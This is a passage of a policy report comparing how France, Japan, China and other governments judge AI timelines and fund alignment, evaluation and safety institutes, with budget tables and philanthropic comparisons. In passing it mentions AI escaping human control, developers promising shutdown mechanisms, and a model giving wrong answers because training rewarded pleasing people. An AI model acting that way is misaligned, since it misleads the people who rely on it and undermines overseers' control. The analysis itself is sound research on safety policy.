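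The National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research, and the science ministry are obvious places to look for that public money. Some people at the foundation know about alignment. *关于人工智能全球治理的分析* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025), three of whose five authors work there, reviews 920 papers on AI governance and recommends more work on a global framework for value alignment and on using AI to govern AI. It isn't a call for proposals, and it doesn't report the number or size of the foundation's grants.

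Programme headings are too broad to show how much money goes to alignment research, narrowly defined. The foundation's programme on explainable and general-purpose AI, for example, could pay for research on what happens inside a language model or for better medical image recognition. City support is harder to divide between safety and other work, since a laboratory can use the same computers to train a model and to study its safety. Military and classified work would remain hidden, as it largely does in the United States. Without a breakdown by project, any total for China, narrow or broad, would be a guess.

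The timing of the papers is a modest clue about motives. Researchers published the 57 papers of April 2026 months before the third framework and the *Qiushi* essay, and had probably started many of them in 2025 or earlier, so the recent warnings can't explain the growth in papers. If the warnings do bring in new public money, it should appear first in calls for proposals in 2027, and in published research a year or more later.

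## What does France expect from AI, and what does it fund?

French officials have long worried more about falling behind in AI than about losing control of it. In autumn 2026, President Emmanuel Macron began to stress the dangers too. Ministers don't seem to have given a date for AGI. France appears to have no public programme whose stated purpose is alignment research. Its main new commitment to AI safety is €13.5 million for research on evaluation.

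### The AI Commission expected gradual change

In March 2024 a government commission led by the economist Philippe Aghion and the former technology executive Anne Bouverot reported on what France should do about AI. Its English summary, the Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Our AI* (2024), has one section on the "worrying weakness" of France and Europe and another on innovating "to control our future". Control here seems to mean a country controlling its own economy, rather than people controlling AI, which is what the word usually means in the British debate.

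The commission expected neither mass unemployment nor an automatic rise in growth. It wrote that AI would not replace people in the next few years, and that nobody should overestimate its effects in the short term or underestimate them in the long term. This is the closest France has to an official timeline, and it is fairly long. But it concerns AI's effects on society, so someone could accept it and still expect a laboratory to build AGI by 2030.

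AGI and existential risk had little influence on the commission's recommendations. It called for about €5 billion of public money a year for five years, mainly for training, computing power, research and companies. Its members included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who has called fears of extinction ridiculous, and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, France's best-known AI developer. Mistral stood to gain from such a plan, but LeCun held his view on extinction long before he advised the government.

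Parliament's science office took a similar line when it presented its own report on AI. According to the Assemblée nationale, the office's members quoted Marie Curie to argue that people should understand AI instead of fearing it. They also quoted the novelist Georges Bernanos, as did the government's AI committee in 2025. In the 1940s Bernanos warned that a civilisation of machines would depend on obedience and irresponsibility. His concern about control was that people would stop using their own judgement, not that machines would escape.

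### The Paris summit put safety inside a longer list

Britain devoted the Bletchley summit to safety. Two leaders' summits later, in February 2025, France called its event the AI Action Summit and gave it five themes: the future of work, innovation, governance, AI for the common good, and trust, which included safety. Fabien Le Voyer directs the AI programme at Inria, France's national computer science institute. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), he said safety institutes from several countries would run joint tests at the summit.

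Investment got far more attention. Macron announced €109 billion of private money for data centres and AI in France, including tens of billions from investors in the United Arab Emirates and Canada. He also announced a third phase of the national AI strategy, according to the state auditor, the Cour des comptes (2025).

The new agenda doesn't prove that French officials had longer timelines than British ones, because a host that is behind in building AI has good reason to talk about investment whatever it expects from the technology. France also launched a national institute for AI evaluation and security (INESIA) on January 31, a few days before the summit, so it hadn't abandoned safety. But the government presented the institute mainly as a way to make people comfortable with AI. The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* ("Making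 France an AI power", 2025) lists INESIA among the means of "taming" AI, alongside public discussions in cafés. It also calls the institute a first in Europe, although Britain had opened its own more than a year earlier.

### What changed in 2026

The official tone was still calm in the spring. *Où va l'IA ?* (2026) records an April 2 hearing held by OPECST, Parliament's science office, and its subtitle is a question about which innovations will serve which uses, though the chairman, Senator Stéphane Piednoir, said that the advances were sometimes dizzying. The same month, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, the government's advisory council on AI, responded to Anthropic's Mythos model in *IA et cybersécurité* (2026). The council noted that reactions ranged from panic to denial, and described the model as part of the long-running contest between attack and defence in cybersecurity.

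On June 16 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced another €655 million for AI. Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026) reports that the money would support infrastructure, computing power, research, companies and industry. Lecornu warned, "We cannot accept new strategic dependencies", and said that the domestic intelligence service would replace the American data company Palantir with a French supplier. He didn't mention AI escaping control in the remarks that Xinhua reported.

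By the autumn, Macron was warning about the dangers of AI. On September 25, appearing with Pope Leo XIV, he called for an international organisation for AI (Noovo Info, *IA*, 2026), which the AI Commission had already proposed in 2024. His remarks on November 9 are stronger evidence of his concern. Hosting about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, he said that AI was advancing very fast and posed "real risks to our collective security" (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

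The declaration from that meeting, the Paris Call, names misalignment and loss of control. Developers promised to build ways of shutting down their models, even during training and internal use, and governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments among the signatories, including Britain and Japan. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacked enforcement power. The declaration also sets no shared limits on how much risk is acceptable.

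The declaration also doesn't commit anyone to spend money. Its signatories want to reduce the risk of misalignment through common standards, tests and incident reports. These could reveal that a model has the wrong goals, but the declaration contains no plan to fund research into how to correct them.

Six days later Macron said he wanted Europe to have a gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028, which would cost about €50 billion over five years, according to Njeh (2026), in *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul*. He said this would let Mistral stay in the competition "or even go further". On December 2 France and six other states launched an initiative with the European Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes it as pooling public computing power and private investment to create a laboratory for "sovereign" AI research. The next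 day Macron again urged Europe to invest faster, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026).

The French view of the danger has probably shifted since the summer. The change is clearer in Macron's own words than in the Paris Call, whose text nine governments and several companies had to agree on. There is much less evidence that French AI timelines have changed. A plan to buy computing power "as quickly as possible" suggests that Macron thinks the next few years will be decisive for European industry, but he could believe that without expecting AGI. His spending priorities look the same as they did in February 2025.

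### INESIA brings together people who work elsewhere

INESIA has four members, all of which existed before it:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing
- PEReN, a government team of experts on digital regulation

The prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise department jointly steer INESIA. Le Voyer said that INESIA has no legal personality and that the state created no new entity. It therefore can't hire researchers or sign contracts in its own name. Its staff are researchers and engineers from the four members, whose budgets almost certainly cover their salaries. No headcount or budget for INESIA appears to be public.

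This arrangement is cheap and gave France experienced people straight away. LNE alone had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems by the time INESIA opened, according to LNE (2025). But each member has other duties. When the cybersecurity agency has a busy month, an engineer it lends to INESIA may have to go back to handling ordinary intrusions. INESIA also has no budget of its own, so it is hard for Parliament to double its funding, as Britain may now do for its own institute.

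INESIA's mandate is broader than those of the British and American institutes. Le Voyer said it would cover the whole range of systems that the EU's AI Act regulates, not just the most advanced ones. That could include software that sorts job applications. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the Act for the most capable general models, so France doesn't have to pay for all of that supervision itself.

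In practice, INESIA now concentrates on national security. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists four lines of work: cyberattacks, AI agents, sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry, and the manipulation of information. Its description of the work on agents repeats the one for cyberattacks word for word. That may be a copying mistake, in which case INESIA may also be testing whether agents evade human control. Otherwise, it is measuring only how well agents can attack computers.

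INESIA's plans for 2027 are to improve its testing methods, develop French skills in attacking models to find their weaknesses, track incidents, and work more closely with other evaluators in France and abroad. All of this is evaluation rather than alignment research. Still, testing may be a sensible speciality for France. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes France as far behind the United States and China in building models, but hoping that INESIA's expertise will give it a say in AI safety.

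### What the state pays for

France's clearest funding for AI safety is a programme that Inria announced on September 22, 2026. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026) reports a budget of €13.5 million for evaluating the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. The money comes from France 2030, the state's main investment plan. Le Voyer was already describing a research programme on evaluation, led by Inria, when INESIA opened, so the idea predates the events of summer 2026.

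The programme therefore took almost 20 months from plan to launch. In the simple research-lag model, if the average wait for AI is about nine years, a delay that long cuts a project's chance of finishing in time by about a sixth.

The national AI research programme is older and larger. CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024) puts its budget at €73 million over six years, or about €12 million a year. Three public research bodies manage the programme together. Le Voyer mentioned trustworthy AI, the mathematical foundations of AI, and "frugal" AI, which needs less data and computing power. Some of the mathematics could help alignment, since researchers can't steer training well without understanding it, but a method for making a small model more energy-efficient probably won't.

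These sums look small beside other French spending on AI:

| Money | Amount | Period | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inria's evaluation programme | €13.5 million | Not stated | The state |
| National AI research programme | €73 million | Six years from 2024 | The state |
| Lecornu's extra money for AI | €655 million | Not stated | The state |
| Second phase of the AI strategy | €1.1 billion | 2023 to 2025 | The state |
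| Investment in French AI | €2.7 billion | 2024 | Probably mostly private investors |
| Macron's goal for European computing | About €50 billion | Five years | Not settled |
| Pledges at the Paris summit | €109 billion | Several years | Private investors |

Some rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. The €1.1 billion is the most reliable of the large figures because it comes from the state auditor. It paid for a phase whose central aim was to spread AI through the economy, which the government launched without first evaluating the idea. The France 2030 total is much higher, at €3.3 billion for AI in nearly 700 projects, probably because it includes projects in health, farming and defence that use AI. More than €420 million of that went to training and research.

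Lecornu's €655 million may not all be new. Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, could not clearly identify it in the 2027 budget bill, which has no article on AI. France 2030 is a multi-year plan, so the government may be redirecting money that Parliament approved earlier.

No French programme clearly belongs in the narrow count, although individual grants may include some alignment research. The broad count includes Inria's €13.5 million and an unknown amount for INESIA. Even if Inria spent it all in one year, that would be only about a fifth of what Britain had planned to spend annually on its AI Security Institute before the October increase. The French government also hasn't joined Britain's Alignment Project.

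### Does France have anything to align?

The French case for this balance starts from an existing risk. Ministries, hospitals and companies are coming to depend on AI models from a few foreign firms. An American export rule or a change in a company's terms could cut them off overnight, however well aligned the models are. France has started to act on this risk. Imperatrice (2026), in *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*, reported that the government had barred officials from using tools like ChatGPT for work and wanted them to use a French model instead. Lecornu's shared assistant will be open to about a million state employees.

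Another argument is that France would have more influence over alignment if it had its own frontier developer. Developers do most alignment work while they train their models. A French professor can publish a better method but can't make OpenAI or Anthropic adopt it, whereas the government could require a French developer to use it. On this view, France should build frontier models first and can let richer countries pay for alignment research for now, which also suits a smaller economy.

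The argument about dependence is a strong reason to spend on French AI, but it doesn't justify spending almost nothing on alignment. An assistant with a million officials as users already needs to be aligned. Running it on French servers protects it from foreign governments and suppliers but doesn't correct faults in the model. If it misleads the officials who rely on it, France has less control over its administration than before, even though a French company built the model.

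Alignment researchers don't need a national frontier developer either. They can study open models, including Mistral's, and some of the work that Britain funds is in mathematics or economic theory, where France is very strong. But the state can't create expertise in alignment quickly. If it waits until Macron's gigawatt is running at the end of 2028, a five-year project will finish in late 2033. The median American national security practitioner sees an even chance of AGI by an earlier year.

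Success would also make the problem more urgent, because a European laboratory that caught up would be one more competitor in the race. In most versions of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, adding a team raises the risk of disaster. France would then share responsibility for a danger that now comes mostly from abroad.

The two aims hardly compete for money. One per cent of the €50 billion would be €100 million a year, roughly Britain's entire broad count before its October increase. The decision will fall to Macron's successor, because Macron can't stand in the 2027 presidential election. AI policy is already an issue in that election, according to Euronews' *What AI policy for France's next president?* (2026). The computing plan will have barely begun when the new president takes office, so it would still be fairly easy to add an alignment budget to it.

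## What does Japan expect from AI, and what does it fund?

Japanese officials described AI as far more powerful in 2026 than they had in 2025, but they haven't said when they expect AGI. The government's largest commitments are to chips, Japanese AI models and wider use of AI. It is also expanding its safety institute, but neither of its two national AI plans includes an alignment research programme.

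### A law to promote AI

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Cabinet Office's outline of the bill lists four principles: Japan should keep its own ability to develop AI and make the industry more competitive; support AI at every stage from basic research to everyday use; keep its development and use transparent and appropriate; and help lead international cooperation. All four would make sense regardless of how soon AGI arrives.

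The Act requires a national AI plan, and a headquarters made up of the whole cabinet is responsible for it. The Act gives the government few powers over companies. Officials can investigate, guide and advise but can't give orders, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026).

That may soon change. On November 11, 2026, a Cabinet Office working group proposed requiring developers of AI above a certain level of performance to take safety measures and report to the government, which could give them binding orders. A week later it specified that the duties would cover AI that people could misuse for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons. 日本時事新聞 reports that foreign companies would have to comply too, but that penalties would apply only to those that failed to report or disobeyed an order. The government's AI strategy panel outlined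 a bill on November 27, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026).

The working group's proposal is about misuse. Japan had just signed the Paris Declaration, which mentions misalignment and loss of control, but the working group didn't make either a trigger for the new duties. This may matter little in practice, because a model capable enough to escape human control would probably also be good at hacking.

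### Two plans in seven months

The cabinet adopted its first AI plan on December 23, 2025 and replaced it on July 14, 2026, although it had meant to revise the plan only about once a year. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* attributes the early review to rapid advances in AI, and reports that the drafters had models such as Claude Mythos in mind. The difference between the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) and its *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) is the best record of how official thinking has moved:

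| | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | Agents carry out business operations on their own | AI can make and carry out decisions for organisations, and "AI creating AI" is possible |
| Technical risks | Misjudgements, invented facts, inappropriate answers | Large-scale failures from chains of malfunctions |
| Security risks | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks that AI plans, carries out and revises by itself |
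| Safety institute | Double the staff at once | Recruit more technical experts and test frontier models for threats to national security |
| Main aims | Use AI, create AI, make it trustworthy, work alongside it | The same four |

The Cabinet Office uses the phrase "AI creating AI" for AI coding tools that are already in practical use, though the phrase sounds like recursive self-improvement. The British institute's term for this is AI R&D automation.

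### No date for AGI

Neither plan discusses AGI or superintelligence, but the government's advisers do, and they disagree. In April 2026, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* ("Towards a Revision of the AI Basic Plan") collected comments from the working groups revising the plan. One comment was that models wouldn't soon reach anything like AGI and that the extremely fast gains of recent years wouldn't continue. Another was that starting a new drive to organise the data in companies' patched-together old systems, when the debate on AGI was moving at tremendous speed, would be like stepping into a swamp.

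The Cabinet Office recorded both comments without names and adopted neither. The first has aged badly, given the acceleration that METR measured in November.

Members of the strategy panel have raised bigger concerns. At its April meeting, Yuko Harayama, who heads a Tokyo centre for international AI experts, warned that people might become unable to act on systems that exceed the limits of human understanding, a scenario close to loss of control. Yosuke Okada, head of the AI company ABEJA, suggested that Japan might eventually require AI, rather than people, to ensure that other AI is safe. Somebody would then have to make sure that the supervising AI was aligned.

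The nearest thing to a date came at the panel's June meeting, when Hiroaki Kitano of Sony said that AI was on its way to becoming a scientist in its own right, and that in five to ten years a few players might monopolise scientific discovery. That range, 2031 to 2036, includes 2032, the median date for AGI among American national security practitioners. But Kitano is an industry adviser, and Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, told the same meeting only that the technology and the international situation were changing far faster than expected.

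The ruling Liberal Democratic Party has also heard from people who take AGI seriously. For its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), it interviewed Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who called recent progress "only the beginning of an enormous transformation". The white paper is a party document and doesn't commit the government to anything.

Official economic projections are much more modest. In a footnote to the second plan, the Cabinet Office cites a projection that faster adoption of AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently an economy uses its workers and equipment. By 2040 that would make the economy about 3% more productive than it would otherwise be. Cabinet Office slides from July 2026 give a higher figure, a gain of 1.3% a year in output per hour of work from robots, self-driving vehicles and AI together.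 Some of that gain would come from buying more machines, so the two figures can both be right, but neither describes transformative AI.

Like the British Treasury's similar figures, these are still weak evidence of what officials expect. Economists in finance ministries mostly extrapolate from past technologies, and few would include a 20% chance of AGI in an official growth forecast.

### The Japan AI Safety Institute

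The Japan AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. The Cabinet Office and the internal affairs ministry share responsibility for strengthening it. In its 2025 report, Japan AISI contrasts this with Britain's arrangement, where one ministry makes both the policy and the technical decisions. Spreading the work across ministries should help the institute's guidance reach hospitals, banks and factories, but it also means that no single minister has to fund the institute. In April 2026, the government was still looking for a way to fund it reliably and considering whether the Cabinet Office should become jointly responsible for its work.

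The working group on the institute gave it four tasks:

- making "yardsticks" for AI: safety guidelines, benchmarks for AI agents and for industries such as health care and finance, and international standards
- testing models itself, including new products from companies that have signed agreements with it
- collecting information on AI incidents and advising ministries
- leading international cooperation on safety

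These tasks do not include paying outside researchers. The institute has worked mostly on the first task. In 2024 it published guides to what a safety evaluation should cover and to red teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A member of the working group said that for two years it had mainly helped businesses that were nervous about adopting AI. Its testing is less advanced. In April 2026 the full facility for testing frontier models was still a plan, whereas Britain's institute was already testing such models regularly.

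Akiko Murakami, the institute's director, explained its role to the strategy panel using the three lines of defence from corporate risk management. The first line is the staff who do the work, the second sets their rules and checks compliance, and the third audits both. Murakami placed the institute at line "1.5", where it would help companies and ministries work out what is acceptable while the technology is still changing. This is a sensible way to write rules for a hospital chatbot, but it is less useful if nobody yet knows how to make a model follow them.

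The first plan promised to double the institute's staff immediately. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) had reported this from a draft two weeks earlier. Neither plan gives the institute's headcount or budget, so we can't tell how large it will become. As a benchmark, the first plan cites the British institute's staff of about 200 and initial budget of about £100 million, or ¥20 billion.

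That £100 million was the one-off sum for Britain's original taskforce. Britain had planned to spend about ¥12 billion a year at the same exchange rate, but the October 2026 increase may raise that to ¥20 billion after all. Japan would then have to spend considerably more to match its British benchmark than it would have a year ago.

The institute's running costs belong in the broad count. Its work could contribute to alignment, since researchers can use a good test for deception to measure how well their methods work. But some members of the working group already doubted that the institute had enough staff for its existing duties, and the second plan adds frontier testing and cybersecurity.

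### Research that comes close to alignment

Japan's publicly funded AI research overlaps with alignment in several places. The National Institute of Informatics opened a centre for large language models in 2024. The centre builds models that work well in Japanese, publishes them along with much of their training data, and studies how to make them more transparent and reliable. The Japan Science and Technology Agency, which funds university research, has supported work on trustworthy AI since 2020.

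Reliability and alignment are different problems. A model that helps a city office answer questions about pensions is unreliable if it invents a rule because its training data contained too little pension law. Better data may solve that problem. But if the model has learned the correct rule and still gives a wrong answer because training rewarded it for pleasing people, it is misaligned, and more pension law won't help. Open models help researchers study both problems by letting them trace a bad answer back through the training process. A grant to the centre could therefore support alignment research even if the grant's title mentions only transparency.

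The second plan promises support for "AI control functions" in a measure against misinformation, and the only examples the Cabinet Office gives there are watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content. The term could also cause confusion, because it sounds like research on keeping powerful AI within limits. Elsewhere, the plan calls for technical standards that build control functions into the design of AI models. This is closer to alignment, but the plan attaches no research programme or funding to it.

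Japan's Moonshot programme, which funds ambitious long-term research, has given one of the few official dates for very capable AI. One of its goals, set in 2020, is to develop robots by 2050 that learn by themselves and act alongside people. That is a long timeline, but the goal predates ChatGPT, and 2050 is a common date for such research goals. Work on robots that behave well around people could overlap with alignment, although much of it is about movement and perception.

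The narrow count for Japan is therefore unknown, but probably not zero. Calculating it would require the budget and description of each project at the informatics institute and the science agency. Japan is not among the foreign governments that fund alignment research through Britain's Alignment Project.

### Chips, domestic models and a shortage of workers

The sums for building AI are much larger and easier to find. In 2024 the government promised more than ¥10 trillion of public support for AI and chips by fiscal 2030, including grants, loans and guarantees. That averages about ¥1.4 trillion a year over seven years. A Japanese institute with a yearly budget of ¥20 billion would cost about 1.4% of that yearly average.

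Onoda told the strategy panel in June that public and private investment in AI and chips could exceed ¥100 trillion by fiscal 2040. The second plan divides this into ¥23.1 trillion for AI specialised in particular industries, ¥10.5 trillion for AI that controls robots and other machines, and ¥68 trillion that seems to be for chips, though the English translation is garbled. The plan doesn't separate public money from private, so the total can't be compared directly with a safety budget. Yoshihiro Kawahara, an engineering professor on the panel, thought that even this much could do little more than plant seeds, because a single self-driving car company may need trillions of yen over ten years.

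The government also helps companies train their own models. In *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* (2025), a presentation on AI competitiveness and safety, Tsuruoka (鶴岡) of the economy ministry describes GENIAC, a programme that has helped Japanese developers obtain computing power since February 2024. Tsuruoka's main reason for the programme is Japan's "digital deficit". In 2024 the country spent ¥6.7 trillion more on foreign digital services than it earned from selling its own abroad, and dependence on foreign AI could widen the gap.

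Japan's push for AI adoption responds to an even older problem, its shortage of workers. According to the July slides, the working-age population outside Tokyo has fallen by about 15 million in 30 years, and AI, robots and self-driving vehicles could save labour equal to about 12 million workers. Many governments fear that AI will take people's jobs, but Japan hopes that it will do jobs for which there are no longer enough people. By July the government had made its own AI system, GENAI, available to 180,000 public employees. According to News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*, it has also begun to review rules that hold back AI and self-driving vehicles, with recommendations due around May 2027. The government was working on stricter rules for the most dangerous models in the same month as this review.

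### Long timelines, or a chosen role?

Officials may have chosen this balance because they don't expect transformative AI soon. The modest productivity figures, the investment totals for 2040 and the absence of AGI from both plans are consistent with that view. If ministers think AI will spread gradually over 15 years, it is reasonable for them to manage it with guidelines and sector benchmarks and fund alignment research later.

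The other explanation is that officials see adoption and standards as Japan's role regardless of when advanced AI arrives. One working-group member argued that Japan couldn't win by copying countries that are several years ahead and have vastly larger budgets. But Japan has factories with large amounts of unpublished data, a strong robot industry, and a diplomatic record that includes leading the Hiroshima AI Process, an international effort to agree on principles for advanced AI. On this view, the Americans and the British will do the alignment research, and Japan will turn the results into standards. In Jones's model, an economy of Japan's size also has a selfish reason to leave that research to others.

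The second explanation seems stronger, although both probably contribute. Between December and July, the Cabinet Office's description of AI changed a great deal while its four aims stayed the same. If long timelines were the main reason for those aims, the shock of 2026 should have changed them more. The emphasis on testing and cyber defence did change, in a way that suits a country that plans to use other countries' models. However, seven months is a short time for a government to rethink its priorities, and officials may have accepted that AI agents are here without accepting that AGI is near.

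Researchers could get better evidence by asking the strategy panel and the officials who work with it for their probabilities of AGI by 2030, 2035 and 2040, under a single definition. The first explanation would gain support if they expect AGI late, and the second if they expect it early but still prefer to work on standards. A member of the Diet, Japan's parliament, could also ask Onoda whether the government has considered funding alignment research and, if it decided against this, whether that was because of timing or because it expected other countries to pay.

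The fiscal 2027 budget will be the first full one since the second plan, and the cabinet usually approves a draft in late December. If the safety institute received a large increase and spent all of it on testing and standards, that would fit the idea that Japan has chosen that role. Grants for research on how to correct a misaligned model would be a change of direction, and would suggest that the events of 2026 had changed what officials think Japan needs to do itself.

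## Do governments that expect powerful AI sooner spend more on alignment?

Britain is the only one of the five countries where official alarm about AI and spending on AI safety have clearly risen together. Even there, most of the funding for alignment research came before ministers became alarmed, and the latest funding goes mainly to testing, cyber defence and biosecurity. In the other four countries, there is too little evidence to tell whether alarm and spending are linked.

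### The five countries side by side

| | United Kingdom | United States | China | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest official statement on timing | AI that improves itself without people is much nearer than it was (November 2026) | AI will bring a new industrial revolution, no date given (July 2025) | AI models have begun to improve themselves (September 2026) | AI is advancing very fast (November 2026) | "AI creating AI" is possible (July 2026) |
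| Narrow count per year | Up to £26m, or $35m (medium) | None found (low) | Unknown | None found (medium) | Unknown |
| Broad count per year | Up to £86m, or $115m (medium) | About $15m (medium) | Unknown | €3m to €14m, or $4m to $16m (low) | Unknown |
| Broad count per $1 million of GDP | $29 (medium) | 50 cents (medium) | Unknown | $1 to $5 (low) | Unknown |
| Safety's share of public AI money | 7% to 12% (low) | At most 2% (low) | Unknown | 1% to 4% (low) | Unknown |

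The words in brackets show how reliable each figure is. The dollar figures use a rate of $1.34 to the pound, which Hürriyet Daily News used to convert Britain's October package, and an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro. The GDP comparison uses round figures of £3 trillion, $31 trillion and €3 trillion.

The British figures leave out the October 2026 package. If the government spends the relevant £160 million over three years, the broad count will rise to about £139 million a year ($186 million), or $46 per $1 million of GDP. The American figure covers only CAISI, so it excludes any relevant work at DARPA and NSF. The French range depends on whether Inria spends its €13.5 million in one year or over four, and it excludes the salaries of people who work for INESIA.

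The shares of AI money are the least reliable figures because governments define AI spending differently. The British range compares the AI Security Institute's £240 million with the government's £2 billion AI plan, with and without UKRI's £1.6 billion. The American figure compares CAISI with NSF's AI request alone, so including military AI would make it much smaller. The French figure uses the national AI strategy for 2023 to 2025.

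Published comparisons of safety institutes are older and mix different periods. Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* put funding for 2024/25 at £100 million for the British institute and $10 million for the American one. It called the Japanese and French budgets "unclear", and they still are. In October 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, put most institutes at around $10 million a year and Britain's at about £50 million, according to the personal website veda.ng. Britain's AI Security Institute calls itself the largest government team working on AI safety and security, but nobody can properly compare all the institutes' staffs without headcounts for Japan and France.

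### Private money is now much larger

Philanthropies spend far more on AI safety than any of these governments is known to. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers 13 funders, whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, up from roughly $570 million in 2025. A little of this money is counted twice because some funders give to each other, and many of the figures are best guesses.

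More than half comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, then $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, about 23 times CAISI's budget for the year.

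Much of the $1 billion would fall outside the narrow count. Transformer found that the same funder spent only around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, or 7% of the total it reports for that year. If the share were still 7%, about $70 million of the $1 billion would go to alignment research, twice Britain's narrow count.

The share has almost certainly risen. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million (about £119 million) for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Irving was the AI Security Institute's chief scientist when Britain launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. The grant is more than four times what the Alignment Project has awarded and almost exactly what the Treasury added for the whole institute in October. Irving's move may also help explain why a second round of British grants became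 unlikely, though that is a guess.

AI companies don't publish comparable safety budgets. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI used about 12%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes such figures as a way for the public to follow AI development. One week at one company is limited evidence, but if Anthropic spends more than about $2 billion a year on research computing, as it very probably does, 6% of that would exceed Britain's broad count.

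The number of people working on AI safety is also small. In March 2026, the columnist Parmy Olson reckoned in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that they might all fit on a single transatlantic flight. Published research is a poor substitute for staff figures. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* uses an AI model to sort companies' publications by title, but warns that a list of papers and a company's blog aren't comparable.

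With this much private money available, a finance ministry can more easily justify not funding alignment research than it could in 2024. But Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and governments are well placed to train people. Public funding can also be more independent of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million this year, owns a large stake in OpenAI.

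### Does the order by belief match the order by spending?

Britain expects powerful AI soonest and has the highest known spending on alignment. The other countries are hard to rank because only the United States and France have a broad count of spending to compare with Britain's. American officials probably expect powerful AI sooner than French ones do, given the president's Super Intelligence Force and the Action Plan's forecast of a new industrial revolution. That would put the United States second and France third by belief.

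Ranking the governments by dollars spent on alignment probably gives the same order as ranking them by how soon they expect powerful AI, although France might be slightly ahead of the United States in spending if Inria spends its money quickly. Relative to GDP, France spends at least twice as much as the United States, so the two rankings differ.

Even a perfect match between the two rankings would prove little. Three countries can be ranked in only six ways, so two unrelated rankings would agree by chance one time in six. Reliable figures for China and Japan would make the test much more informative, though it still couldn't show what caused the pattern. Five countries can be ranked in 120 ways, and two unrelated rankings would match perfectly, or with only two consecutive places swapped, about one time in 24.

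A single spending decision could also change the ranking, even if officials' timelines stayed the same. If Japan matched the ¥20 billion that its first AI plan gives as a British benchmark, it would spend about ¥31 per ¥1 million of GDP, slightly more than Britain did before October.

A bigger problem is that most of the statements in the table are newer than the budgets, which governments mostly set in 2025 or earlier. At that time, British ministers called AGI uncertain, while the White House was already predicting a new industrial revolution. By those earlier statements, the United States could easily rank above Britain in its belief in short timelines, yet it spent about a sixtieth as much relative to its economy. The comparison across countries therefore gives almost no support to the idea that believing in short timelines raises spending.

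### Did money follow belief, or come before it?

In Britain, whether spending rose before or after official language changed depends on which spending we count. By the broad count, it rose afterward. Burnham acknowledged AI's "risks to national security" in the Commons in September 2026, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, and the Treasury announced the extra money for the institute the next month.

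The narrow count rose earlier. When the government launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, it called alignment "one of the most urgent technical challenges of our time" and also argued that solving it would remove one of the largest barriers to using AI. Ministers could accept that second argument without expecting AGI soon. Irving was more worried, and Transformer reported his warning that alignment research wasn't keeping up with AI development.

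Scientists inside the institute believed that AI was advancing quickly, and their belief may have led to the alignment grants. They had a budget and some freedom to use it. A researcher who looked only at ministers' speeches would conclude that the funding came before the belief.

The other countries provide little further evidence. Congress set the same $10 million ceiling for the American centre under two presidents with very different views of AI risk. France's evaluation programme was already under discussion in January 2025, long before Macron's warnings of autumn 2026. Japan changed its description of AI between December 2025 and July 2026, but its first full budget since then isn't out yet. China's spending on alignment is unknown.

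This is moderately good evidence that growing alarm raised Britain's broad count, but it comes from one country and one budget. It provides no evidence that ministers' timelines raised the narrow count anywhere.

### Did the mix of spending change?

Governments have moved towards evaluation and defence. According to the tally in EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), £415 million of the £621 million itemised in Britain's October announcement goes to four security programmes. The AI Security Institute gets less than a third of the £415 million, and biosecurity and cyber defence get the rest.

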